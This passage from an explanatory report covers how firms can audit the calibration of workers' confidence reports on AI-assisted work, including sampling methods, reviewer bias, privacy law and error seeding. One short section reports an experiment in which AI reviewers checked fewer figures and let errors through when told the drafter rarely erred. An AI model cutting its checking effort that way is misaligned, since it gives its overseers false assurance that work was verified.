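She loses little money by misreporting. Suppose the firm pays a bonus of $100 on each scored output, minus $100 times the penalty. Reporting 80% costs her $1 on average if the firm scores the brief, but if the firm scores only one output in twenty, the expected cost is 5 cents. Ten minutes of answering a reviewer's questions is worse than losing 5 cents. If she would pay $5 to avoid the review, the bonus would have to reach $10,000 per scored output before honest reporting was worth her while.

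This kind of misreporting can look like overconfidence. Suppose workers in the invented firm report 80% confidence in 1,000 of the 1,500 outputs they actually believe are 60% likely to be right. The 80% level then contains 3,500 outputs, of which 2,600 are right. Accuracy there falls from 80% to 74%, and the audit finds a gap of 6 points, although nobody's beliefs have changed. Training these workers to judge their work better wouldn't help, since they already judge it well.

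Making the review less unpleasant is likely to help more than raising the bonus. The reviewer can do the extra work instead of the analyst, and the analyst's manager needn't count how often she asks for a review. If the firm also reviews some high-confidence work at random, an analyst can no longer be sure of avoiding review by reporting 80%.

### What happens when people understand the scoring rule

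Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* that showing people exactly how the rule works can make them less truthful, even though it might seem fair and helpful to show workers.

One experiment with University of Pittsburgh students used a variant called the binarized scoring rule, in which the quadratic penalty reduces a person's chance of winning a fixed prize, here $8, instead of the amount paid. In theory, this makes honest reporting the best strategy even for people who dislike risk. The students had to report the probability, shown on their screens, that a random draw would select a red urn rather than a blue one, say 80%.

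All the students heard that truthful reporting would give them the best chance of winning. What varied was how much they knew about the numbers behind that statement:

| What students knew about the incentives | False reports |
|---|---|
| No numbers | 21.7% |
| The chance of winning for each possible report | 41.5% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% |

Another group started without the numbers and learned them gradually through feedback. False reports in this group rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

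The numbers made a false report look attractive. When the true probability of red was 80%, an honest report gave a 96% chance of the prize if the urn was red and 36% if it was blue. Reporting 70% changed these to 91% and 51%. That lowered the overall chance from 84% to 83%, because red was four times as likely as blue, but the 15-point gain was easier to notice than the difference in likelihood. Among students who saw the numbers, false reports tended to shift towards 50%. One wrote that sticking to 50% secured a 75% chance of winning whichever urn came up.

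*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the drift. In a firm, this drift could hide overconfidence. A worker who is 95% confident but reports 85% to limit the damage from a possible error would look well calibrated if their work was right 85% of the time.

Paying for accurate reports may not be worthwhile. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, compared the binarized rule and another incentive scheme with simply asking people for their honest estimate. According to a summary from their research network, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, neither scheme improved accuracy on average, and the binarized rule led to larger errors than asking did. An earlier online comparison, *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021), found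 no difference in average accuracy between the two schemes and a flat fee when people only had to report a probability they had been given. However, Danz and colleagues cite several older studies in which people who were paid for accuracy gave better reports than people who weren't.

This evidence favours starting without a bonus, though all of it comes from people who had no manager to impress and no extra review to avoid. If a firm does pay a bonus, it can follow Caplin and colleagues, who told participants that honest reporting would maximise their chance of a bonus but gave few details of the formula. The firm should give the details to anyone who asks. Danz and colleagues made that offer to the 60 students who saw no numbers, and one accepted. If the firm tells workers that honest reporting is in their interest, that also has to be true, and it won't be if a report of 70% leads to an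 unpleasant review.

### Who should see the reports

Workers may also misstate their confidence to look good, even when the official rules don't reward it. A field experiment on a closely related question shows that this motive can be strong.

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, to sort blurred images into 16 categories. In each of 50 rounds, a worker chose a category and then saw an AI's recommendation. If the two differed, the worker could keep the original answer or switch. Workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, and none was as accurate alone. The job paid $10, and 30% of workers would receive an offer to repeat it for $20, with a score from a human resources specialist helping to decide who received one.

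Almog randomly varied what the specialist would see: only final accuracy for a third of the workers, and for the rest, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Everyone knew that the specialist was instructed to pick the people likely to be most accurate on the same task, again with AI, so workers had no official reason to hide their use of it.

Workers still used the AI less when the specialist could see their reliance. They switched to its answer on 26.2% of images instead of 30.5%, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their initial answers, but these were no more accurate. They also didn't get better at choosing which recommendations to reject. Their accuracy fell about as much as Almog would expect if they had overridden the AI at random. Telling half of these workers that the specialist knew about their strong track records made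 no difference.

Workers' fears had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to score one another's profiles, with pay that depended on choosing accurate partners. They still marked people down for using AI, and three extra switches lowered a profile's score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

Almog measured reliance on AI, not reported confidence, but another part of the experiment suggests that the same worry would affect confidence reports. Workers could choose one compliment for their public Upwork feedback. "Confidence in your own judgment" was chosen by 11.9% of those whose AI use was private and 25.8% of those told that the feedback would also show whether they used AI more than average. People who feel that using AI makes them look unsure have an obvious reason to overstate their confidence on a form that their manager will read.

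The simplest protection is to keep managers from seeing individual reports. The people running the audit need access to them so they can link each report to an output and a verdict. Managers can see results for groups large enough that no one can be identified, and workers can see their own results. If low confidence triggers a review, whoever assigns reviewers must also see the reports that trigger one, but the worker's line manager doesn't need to.

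### Whether to use the reports in pay or discipline

There is a reasonable case for using workers' confidence ratings. An analyst who marks a doubtful brief 60% may save the firm from an expensive mistake, and it seems unfair that she earns nothing for it while a colleague who marks everything 95% looks more capable. A worker who reports 95% confidence in a draft they never opened has also done something worse than make an error.

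Workers can lower their stated confidence without improving their work. Suppose the invented firm starts disciplining people for confident errors, and workers respond by marking all their 95% work as 80%. The firm would then record none of the 900 confident errors, but all 2,000 material errors would remain. The relabelled outputs are right 85% of the time, so the workers who were overconfident would now appear underconfident. The firm would also lose its only way to tell its 85% work from its 80% work.

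Tying pay to confidence reports has a similar problem. A bonus would have to be enormous to compete with a worker's other interests, and a small one would mostly draw attention to the scoring. It is better to keep confidence reports out of both pay and discipline. A firm that suspects someone of releasing unread drafts can investigate that directly, for example by asking what they checked. Firms should put this policy in writing before collecting any reports, because workers who expect it to change will answer as if it already had.

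### Data protection and the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, the purpose a firm gives for collecting the reports also has legal force. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a confidence report that the firm can link to a worker is personal data. Replacing names with codes doesn't change this if the firm keeps the key. The firm needs a legal basis for collecting the reports, must tell workers what they are for, and may collect only what that purpose requires. It can't later reuse them for an incompatible purpose. A firm that collects reports to measure calibration and then uses one analyst's record at a dismissal hearing is therefore taking a legal risk as well as breaking a promise. Member states can add their own rules on employment data.

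The EU's AI Act, a separate law that regulates AI systems according to risk, treats systems intended to monitor or evaluate workers as high-risk. According to the Act's *Recital 57*, this is because they may appreciably affect people's careers, livelihoods and rights. The main obligations for such systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, amended the Act. The new starting date is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

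A purely statistical audit probably falls outside the AI Act. If people check the outputs and a spreadsheet subtracts accuracy from mean confidence, no AI system is evaluating the workers. This is an inference from what the Act regulates, not an official ruling.

The answer may change if the firm uses AI to do the checking or to rate workers. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, helps to show where the line falls:

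- A law firm's system that turns associates' billing hours and response times into a score for allocating clients is high-risk.
- A courier company's system that looks for labelling and routing errors is not, because it helps employees correct mistakes and any monitoring of them is incidental.
- A system that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions, using anonymised data, falls within a high-risk category but qualifies for an exemption.

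An AI checker that looks for errors in briefs without rating the people who wrote them resembles the courier's system, while one that grades Ines and Karl by name resembles the law firm's. The exemption wouldn't cover the checker that grades them. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, it isn't open to systems that profile people, which includes automated processing of personal data to evaluate their work performance.

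These examples are only guidance. The Commission published its fuller interpretation, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), in May. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, though national regulators will probably follow the Commission. However the Act classifies an audit, the GDPR applies as long as the firm can connect a report to a person, even if its only software is a spreadsheet.

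## Which outputs to audit, and how many

Once workers have reported their confidence, the firm has to choose which outputs to check. Checking all 10,000 of the invented firm's monthly outputs would take 5,000 hours, at half an hour each. Suppose it can check only 200 a month and doesn't know how accurate its outputs are at any confidence level.

Auditing only the outputs that workers doubt is an efficient way to find errors but a bad way to measure calibration. At the 60% confidence level, 40% of outputs contain an error, compared with 15% at the 95% level. But if the firm checked all 1,500 outputs at the 60% level and no others, it would find the 600 errors there and miss the 900 at the 95% level. It would also find that people who said 60% were right 60% of the time, and might conclude that its workers were perfectly calibrated, even though those who said 95% were right only 85% of the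 time.

Errors found by accident can make this worse. Suppose clients complain about 40 errors in the other 8,500 outputs. The firm now knows of 640 errors, 94% of them in work that workers had marked as doubtful. Workers had marked only 30% of all 2,000 errors that month as doubtful, but a manager who saw only the known errors could reasonably conclude that people nearly always know when their work is wrong.

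Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when a test's result determines who gets a more reliable check of whether the test was right. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a made-up example of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if cancer is as common in the patients without biopsies as in those with the same scan result who had one, about 67 patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal scans have cancer, and the scan detected only 57% of all cases.

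The correction depends heavily on those 40 biopsies. If one had shown cancer instead of five, the corrected figure would have been 87%, and if none had, 100%. So a firm that checks all its doubtful outputs but only a few confident ones won't learn much about errors in the confident ones.

### Sampling at every confidence level

The remedy is to draw outputs at random from every stratum and then weight each stratum's result by its share of all outputs. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, set out the formulas for audits of this kind. If stratum *j* has *N*ⱼ of the *N* outputs, and a share *a*ⱼ of the *n*ⱼ outputs checked there are right, then

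estimated accuracy = Σ (*N*ⱼ/*N*) × *a*ⱼ

and the variance of that estimate is

Σ (*N*ⱼ/*N*)² × (1 − *n*ⱼ/*N*ⱼ) × *s*ⱼ²/*n*ⱼ

where *s*ⱼ² is roughly *a*ⱼ(1 − *a*ⱼ). The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth that results from the luck of the draw.

Suppose the invented firm divides its 200 checks in proportion to the size of each stratum, and that the results happen to match the true accuracy exactly:

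| Reported confidence | Share of outputs | Checked | Right | Accuracy | Share × accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 120 | 102 | 85% | 51% |
| 80% | 25% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 20% |
| 60% | 15% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 9% |
| All | 100% | 200 | 160 | | 80% |

The estimate is 80%, with a standard error of about 2.8 points. In about 95% of such samples, the estimate will fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so the firm can be fairly sure that the true accuracy is between about 75% and 85%.

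With proportional samples, the firm would have got the same answer by dividing 160 by 200. The weights matter when the sample isn't proportional. If the firm checked equal numbers at each level and took a plain average of 85%, 80% and 60%, it would report an accuracy of 75% instead of 80%, because the 60% stratum would count as much as the 95% stratum, which is four times its size.

### How to divide the checks

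Weighting corrects the estimate of 75%, but equal samples still give a less precise overall figure. They do give more precise figures for the two smaller strata. These are the standard errors for 200 checks, in percentage points:

| Division of the checks | 95% level | 80% level | 60% level | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (120, 50, 30) | 3.3 | 5.7 | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| Equal (67, 67, 66) | 4.4 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

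The difference can be much larger when most outputs have similar confidence. Choi and colleagues tested this with AI models that answered thousands of multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence in each answer. The models were often overconfident. Because the researchers already knew every correct answer, they could simulate an audit 5,000 times and measure each estimate's error. For GPT-5.5, which was right 80.5% of the time, they grouped the answers by stated confidence and sampled 200 of them. The typical error was 4.56 points when they sampled equally from each group, but 2.46 points when they sampled in proportion to group size. Equal sampling used most of the checks on confidence levels that the model rarely reported.

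The experiment also shows that poorly calibrated confidence can still be useful for stratifying a sample. By the usual formula, a plain random sample would need about 250 checks to match the precision of those 200. Sampling the strata separately saves more checks when accuracy differs more between them, so the saving depends on how well confidence discriminates between correct and incorrect outputs.

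The method should work equally well with workers' reports, although Choi and colleagues studied only models. The weighted estimate is sound because the firm draws at random within each stratum and knows how many outputs each stratum contains. This holds whether a person or a model wrote "95%", and whether or not the figure was justified. If everyone marked all their work 80%, as Ines does, there would be only one stratum and the audit would be a plain random sample. The saving may not be as large with workers' reports, though. In the invented firm, a plain random sample of 200 has a standard error of 2.83 points, and stratifying reduces it only to 2.76. The main benefit there is that the firm is guaranteed 120 checks at the level where it most needs them.

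In theory, the firm could do slightly better by taking more checks from strata where accuracy is closer to 50%, because results vary more there. This method, called Neyman allocation, would move about ten checks from the 95% level to the others and barely change the overall standard error. Choi and colleagues also found little benefit, with a typical error of 2.41 points instead of 2.46, even though they used each stratum's true accuracy, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

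Proportional samples are therefore a good default, with a minimum for small strata. Without the minimum, a firm that offers seven confidence levels might check only two or three outputs at some of them. Thirty is a tolerable minimum, though the result will be rough, as the table shows. The extra checks won't distort the overall figure as long as the firm applies the weights.

### How many checks are enough

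The number of outputs to audit depends on how precise an answer the firm wants, and at which confidence level. For a single stratum, the firm can calculate the number by dividing *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the expected accuracy, by the square of the standard error it wants. If accuracy at the 95% level is around 85%, a standard error of 2.5 points requires about 200 checks at that level alone. Halving the standard error to 1.25 points requires about 800.

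The total number of outputs hardly affects how many need checking, unless the total is small. A firm with 60,000 outputs at the 95% level would need only about 200 checks. If a team had just 400 such outputs, it would need about 135 checks, or a third of its outputs at that level. Financial auditors rely on the same fact. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for the auditors of US public companies, lists population size as having virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small.

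Small teams can combine several months of checks. The invented firm's plan yields 240 checks at the 95% level in two months and 720 in six. But if the firm switches to a new AI model in the third month, the combined figure will mix results from two ways of working, and the older results may be of little use.

### When errors are rare

When 15% of the most confident work is wrong, a sample of 120 will contain about 18 errors. Strong AI systems may leave far fewer errors. If only 1% of that work were wrong, the sample would contain about one error on average, and about 30% of such samples would contain none.

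If *n* random checks find no errors, there may still be errors in the unchecked work, but a firm can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 3/*n*. This is because, if the true error rate is *q*, the chance that all *n* checks come back clean is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. Drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that didn't occur in any trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. A firm can apply it separately to each level of workers' stated confidence.

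The PCAOB's standard has an example that fits the rule. An auditor who will tolerate a 5% fault rate and finds no faults in 60 items may accept the result. If the auditor finds two or more, they may conclude that the risk of the actual rate exceeding 5% is too high.

It is easy to read too much into a small sample with no errors. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) used an AI model to decide which details from clinical trial plans were correct. Human experts then reviewed the 40 decisions in which the model had least confidence and 24 chosen at random from the rest. They upheld 87% of the first group and all 24 of the second. The design was sensible because it covered both doubtful and confident decisions. But finding no errors in 24 decisions shows only that the error rate among the more confident decisions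 is probably below about 12%, close to the 13% found in the least confident group.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates how many clean checks it takes to justify not checking AI drafts at all. In its example, if a draft contains an error, finding it takes 5 minutes on average and fixing it takes 10, while an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes later. Checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, someone has to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

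Even good work will often fail that test. If the true error rate were half the limit, the chance of 352 clean checks in a row would be about 22%. A firm that found one error would need about 560 checks in total to support the same conclusion. It's therefore better to plan for more than the minimum and to fix the number in advance, because these calculations aren't reliable if a firm keeps checking until the figures look good enough.

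Rare errors also make high confidence reports harder to audit. A worker who reports 95% confidence is claiming an error rate of 5%, which 60 checks that find no errors can support. A claim of 99% needs about 300 such checks, and 99.9% needs about 3,000. An AI checker could check 3,000 outputs cheaply, but somebody would first have to measure how often it was wrong.

Measuring a low error rate takes even more checks than putting an upper limit on it. To estimate a rate of 15% with a standard error a quarter of its size, a firm needs about 90 checks. For a rate of 1%, it needs about 1,600. *The Verification Tax* (2026), a mathematical study of how well auditors can measure AI models' calibration, states the general problem as "better models are harder to audit."

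All of these numbers hold only if the checker would have noticed an error. People who rarely come across what they're looking for tend to miss more of it, as *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains. A clean sample may therefore be less reassuring than the rule of three implies.

### Checking high-stakes work more often

An error in a brief for the board usually matters more than one in an internal summary, so a firm may want to check more of the important work. It can do this without distorting its results if it records each output's chance of being chosen.

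Suppose 600 of the invented firm's 6,000 outputs at the 95% level are high-stakes. The firm checks 50 of these and finds 3 errors, then checks 50 of the other 5,400 and finds 8. The unweighted error rate is 11 out of 100, or 11%. But each high-stakes check represents 12 outputs and each of the others represents 108. Weighting the errors by these numbers gives an estimated 3 × 12 + 8 × 108 = 900 errors, or 15% of the 6,000. The unweighted rate would make the workers look 4 percentage points less overconfident than the weighted estimate does.

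Checking more of the work where errors do the most damage tells the firm more about that work, but makes the estimate for the 95% level less precise. Its standard error is about 4.7 points, compared with 3.6 if the firm had drawn all 100 checks at random from the 6,000.

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) develops a more elaborate version for wildlife records from Kenya. The records feed into a biodiversity score that affects payments to landowners, and mistakes in them had inflated the score by 65%, from 4.94 to 8.16. Some mistakes affect the score much more than others. Labelling a cow as a lion adds a rare species, whereas confusing two common, similar animals may change very little. The method updates its predictions after every check and more often selects records where a correction is likely to affect the score. It also picks some records purely at random,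 so that every record has a chance of being checked.

The method typically needed 603 checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 points, compared with 4,021 for an older method that also lets the auditor stop at any time. The saving over ordinary practice is smaller, since a plain random sample analysed with the usual approximate formula needed 1,481. Most firms could get much of the benefit by treating high-stakes work as a separate stratum.

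Some outputs are too important to audit only by sampling. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of sampling, then add the errors they find to the estimate for the remaining items. A firm could do the same with, say, every brief that goes to a regulator.

### Several outputs from the same worker

One worker's outputs tend to resemble each other. If somebody always takes revenue from the wrong column, the tenth brief adds little to what the checker learned from the first nine. Checking 10 outputs from each of 20 workers may still be convenient, because the checker can get to know each person's sources and files.

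The usual adjustment, given in *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients*, is to multiply the variance by

1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

where *m* is the number of outputs per worker. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, measures how alike one worker's outputs are, from 0 for no more alike than anyone else's to 1 for identical results. *Implementing evidence-based recommended practices for the management of patients*, a plan for a hospital trial, gives typical values of 0.063 for measures of what staff do and 0.030 for patient outcomes. Nobody seems to have published a figure for errors in AI-assisted office work. At 0.063, the 200 checks would be worth about 128 independent ones, and the standard error would rise from 2.8 to 3.5 points. If the ICC were 0.3, they would be worth only 54.

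Drawing outputs at random from the whole month avoids the problem if the firm only wants to know that month's accuracy. If it wants to say how its workers perform in general, the similarity matters again, because a few busy people may account for much of the sample. The firm should then calculate clustered standard errors, which allow for the similarity. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends these for tests of AI models in which several questions concern the same passage, and warns that ignoring such groups can make results look more precise than they are.

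When the firm spreads the checks widely, it learns little about individuals. If 100 people share 200 checks, each gets about two, far too few to judge anyone's calibration.

### Keeping the selection unpredictable

Workers who know which outputs the firm will check are likely to take more care over those, and the sample will then overstate the quality of the rest. The PCAOB's *AS 2301*, a standard on how auditors should respond to risk, requires an element of unpredictability for a similar reason. Its suggestions include unannounced checks, varied timing and items that auditors wouldn't normally select. According to the finance publication CFO, the PCAOB also added random selections to the risk-based ones in its own inspections of audit firms, to limit the chance that firms could prepare.

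Workers should know that the audit exists and roughly how often it checks their work, but not which outputs it will pick. The firm can draw the sample by computer after workers have handed in the output and the confidence report, and then lock the report so nobody can revise it.

Proportional sampling also prevents workers from avoiding checks by reporting a different confidence level, because every output in the invented firm has the same 2% chance of selection. If the firm checked outputs marked 60% much more heavily, workers who disliked being checked would have a reason to write 80%.

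The list the firm samples from also has to be complete. As the PCAOB's sampling standard points out, an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. If the firm draws only from completed confidence forms, it will never check the briefs that people sent out without one. It should draw from its document system instead, and treat outputs with no confidence report as a separate stratum. These can't be used to calculate the confidence gap, but they do count towards the firm's accuracy.

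Sometimes a checker can't reach a verdict, perhaps because a source is no longer available. The firm shouldn't replace that output with an easier one. The PCAOB's approach is to ask whether the conclusion would change if the missing items were all faulty. Suppose the firm can check only 115 of the 120 outputs drawn at the 95% level, and 98 of them are right. Accuracy would be 82% if the other five were all wrong and 86% if they were all right. Both figures are well below 95%, so the missing verdicts don't matter much.

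## How to decide whether an output was right

After the firm draws its sample, reviewers have to decide whether each output contains a material error. One reviewer might fail the supplier brief because its revenue figure comes from the wrong year, while another might pass it because they think the client would never notice. If the firm lets each reviewer set their own standard, the confidence gap will depend partly on who reviewed which brief.

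### Writing down what counts as an error

Reviewers need examples as well as a definition. Lijo's examples are a wrong figure, a failing test and a fabricated citation. A firm can build its own list from work that owners have sent back.

Hospitals that test AI-written documents already use lists of error types. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a 2024 pilot, physicians checked 356 AI-drafted visit notes for wrongly included material, omissions, invented content and bias. They graded each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if left uncorrected. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study plan, has seven error categories, including contradictions within a document.

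The audit only needs to know whether an output is right or wrong, but severity grades make that decision more consistent. They also show how much damage the errors could do. For the supplier brief, the grades might look like this:

| Grade | Meaning | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No fault | | Right |
| 1 | Cosmetic | A stray comma | Right |
| 2 | Minor; the owner would fix it | An out-of-date job title | Right |
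| 3 | Material; the owner would send it back | Revenue from the wrong year | Wrong |
| 4 | Serious; acting on it could cause a large loss | No mention that the supplier is insolvent | Wrong |

The firm has to set the cutoff between right and wrong, which falls between grades 2 and 3, before anyone reports confidence or checks an output. Suppose 102 of the 120 outputs checked at the 95% confidence level count as right, including 12 with a grade 2 fault. If the firm later decides that grade 2 counts as wrong, accuracy falls from 85% to 75% and the confidence gap doubles to 20 points, even though the workers reported their confidence under the original cutoff.

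### What reviewers shouldn't see

A reviewer who sees that the analyst was 95% sure may check the work less carefully. Lijo tested something similar with AI reviewers, which checked briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. People may behave differently, but they have the same reason to save effort on work they expect to be right. Reviewers would then be most likely to miss errors in the most confident work, and overconfident workers would look well calibrated. So the firm should hide the confidence report from reviewers.

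When a second person reviews the same output, the firm should also hide the first verdict. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center does this with firearms evidence. Normally the second examiner can read the first one's notes and conclusions. The laboratory hid them in 40 cases, and the two examiners reached different conclusions in eight. They settled all eight by discussion. Some of those disagreements might never have come up if the second examiner had read the first one's conclusions.

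### Double review and disagreements

Reviewing everything twice would double the cost, so the firm can give a random fifth of its sample to a second reviewer. The share of verdicts on which two reviewers agree is a poor guide to their reliability, because two people who pass almost everything will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

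Here are two invented pairs of reviewers, each with 100 outputs:

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 78 | 90 |
| Both fail | 12 | 0 |
| Disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 71.8% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.65 | −0.05 |

(Each reviewer is the stricter one in half of the disagreements. In the first pair, each passes 83 outputs, so chance agreement is 0.83² + 0.17².)

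The second pair never agreed on an error. Kappa can vary widely when errors are rare, so the firm should report the counts with it.

Reviewers may be wrong even when they all agree. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had eight versions of an AI set-up sort about 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic. On 191 questions, all eight agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' label. Yorke also shows why a firm shouldn't drop disputed outputs. Keeping only the questions on which all eight versions agreed raised the main version's measured accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels had changed.

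Somebody therefore has to settle the disputes. In Houston, the two examiners talk first, and a third makes an independent examination if they can't agree. Talking is quick and works well when one person overlooked something, but a senior reviewer may win an argument because of rank. The firm should record both verdicts before the conversation and hide who gave which from any third reviewer. Babaeipour and colleagues took a similar precaution when they built their reference answers. They gave their AI adjudicator three candidate answers in random order, without indicating which came from a person.

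Reviewers also need to be able to say that they can't decide. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports on 51 test cases from the Houston programme. Examiners never declared a false match or a false exclusion, but they called 31% of the true matches and 74% of the true non-matches inconclusive. Counting only definite conclusions would have given the laboratory a perfect record that left out most of the non-matches. A firm should count its undecided outputs and treat them as it treats missing verdicts.

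### Figures, code and advice

Figures are the easiest to check. The reviewer opens the source and confirms the number, year, currency and company. This is much faster if the worker recorded where each figure came from. A figure can match its source and still be the wrong one to use, for example if a brief about a subsidiary gives the whole group's revenue.

The reviewer checks code by running tests, but passing tests show only that the code works in the situations they cover. A program that converts invoices into euros could pass every test and still use today's exchange rate for last year's invoices, because nobody tested an old invoice. If the same AI wrote the program and the tests, it may have misunderstood the task in the same way in both. The reviewer should add tests that neither the worker nor the AI has seen, and read the most important parts of the code.

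Advice is harder to judge. If the analyst recommends renewing the supplier's contract, the reviewer can split her memo into claims (deliveries were late twice last year, switching would cost $200,000) and check each one. *What's Going On With Me* reports this kind of check on letters that GPT-4 wrote to patients from their hospital discharge letters. Of the 860 sentences, 88% were medically correct and 31 were incorrect. About a quarter contained medical information that GPT-4 had added, so checking those took medical knowledge as well as the discharge letter.

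This method misses whatever the memo leaves out. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, a pilot with 62 patient charts, 84% of AI summaries scored well for accuracy but 45% scored badly for omitting relevant information. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, points out that omissions are hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. Reading the memo first may make them harder to catch, as seeing an AI's plan did in the event-planning experiments. So the reviewer should list what the memo ought to cover before opening it.

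A recommendation can rest on ten true claims and still not follow from them. After checking the claims, the reviewer still has to decide whether the owner would send the whole memo back, which depends on whether the advice was defensible given the information available at the time. A fire at the supplier's factory a month later doesn't necessarily make the advice wrong.

Reviewers shouldn't fail a memo just because they would have written a different one. Babaeipour and colleagues note that some facts in a clinical trial plan can be copied almost directly, while others have several valid forms, so comparing an output with one reference answer may underrate good work. A firm should report accuracy separately for figures, code and advice, since judgments of advice depend more on the reviewer's opinion.

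### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Suppose reviewers pass 98% of right outputs, which is their true-pass rate, and 30% of wrong ones, which is their false-pass rate. If accuracy is *a*, the outputs they pass are a mixture of the two:

pass rate = true-pass rate × *a* + false-pass rate × (1 − *a*)

Solving for *a* gives

*a* = (pass rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

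If reviewers pass 98% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, and they pass 85% of the sample, true accuracy is (0.85 − 0.30) / (0.98 − 0.30) = 0.55 / 0.68, or about 81%. In a thousand outputs, about 809 would be right and 191 wrong. Reviewers would pass about 793 of the right ones and 57 of the wrong ones, for a total of 850.

The invented firm's accuracy figures assumed perfect checkers. With these more realistic reviewers, it would see the following:

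| Reported confidence | True accuracy | Pass rate | True gap (points) | Apparent gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 88% | +10 | +7 |
| 80% | 80% | 84% | 0 | −4 |
| 60% | 60% | 71% | 0 | −11 |
| All (mean 86%) | 80% | 84% | +6 | +2 |

Most of the firm's measured overconfidence has disappeared, and workers whose confidence in their doubtful work was exactly right now look far too modest. The distortion reverses when accuracy is above about 94%, because so few outputs are wrong that failing 2% of the right ones affects the pass rate more than letting wrong ones through. Work that is 99% right would have a pass rate of 97.3%.

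The correction makes the estimate less certain. With 200 checks and a pass rate of 85%, the standard error is 2.5 points, and the correction divides this by 0.68, which raises it to 3.7. The reviewers' error rates are also estimates, and Choi and colleagues give a formula that includes this uncertainty. If the firm measured each error rate on 50 outputs, the standard error would be 4.8 points, and adding thousands of checks to the 200 would not bring it below 3.0.

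A bigger worry is that the false-pass rate may vary with the worker's stated confidence. When a worker is 95% confident, any remaining errors are ones the worker missed, so reviewers may be more likely to miss them too. If reviewers pass half of those errors instead of 30%, a pass rate of 85% means a true accuracy of only 73%. The firm should try several plausible false-pass rates before it relies on the corrected figure.

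### Planting errors on purpose

Double review helps estimate these rates, but an error that both reviewers miss goes unrecorded. Ordinary sampling has the same limit, because it counts only the errors that someone finds. If the firm seeds the work with a known number of errors, it can count how many the reviewers miss.

The safest way to seed an error is to put it in a copy. For example, after an analyst hands in her brief, the audit team copies it, replaces this year's revenue with last year's, and puts the copy among the reviewer's ordinary work. The original goes to the client as usual. The team logs the change and deletes the copy afterwards. Seeded copies measure how often reviewers miss errors, not how often workers make them, so they don't count towards workers' accuracy.

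To find out whether workers catch errors, the firm has to plant some in the AI's draft before the worker reads it. This is riskier, since a planted error could reach a client. The firm would have to hold each output with a planted error until one person had removed the error and another had confirmed it was gone.

Houston's laboratory shows how much work it takes to make convincing seeds. Its quality team makes up whole cases with known answers and submits them as if they came from the police. These test cases are about 5% of the caseload. The team uses staff members' fingerprints under false names and keeps the prints out of state and national databases. Analysts know that the programme exists. They earn a gift card for spotting a test case and pay $1 for a wrong guess, and the team learns from the correct guesses what gave the cases away. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 test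 cases and spotted 51, some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer.

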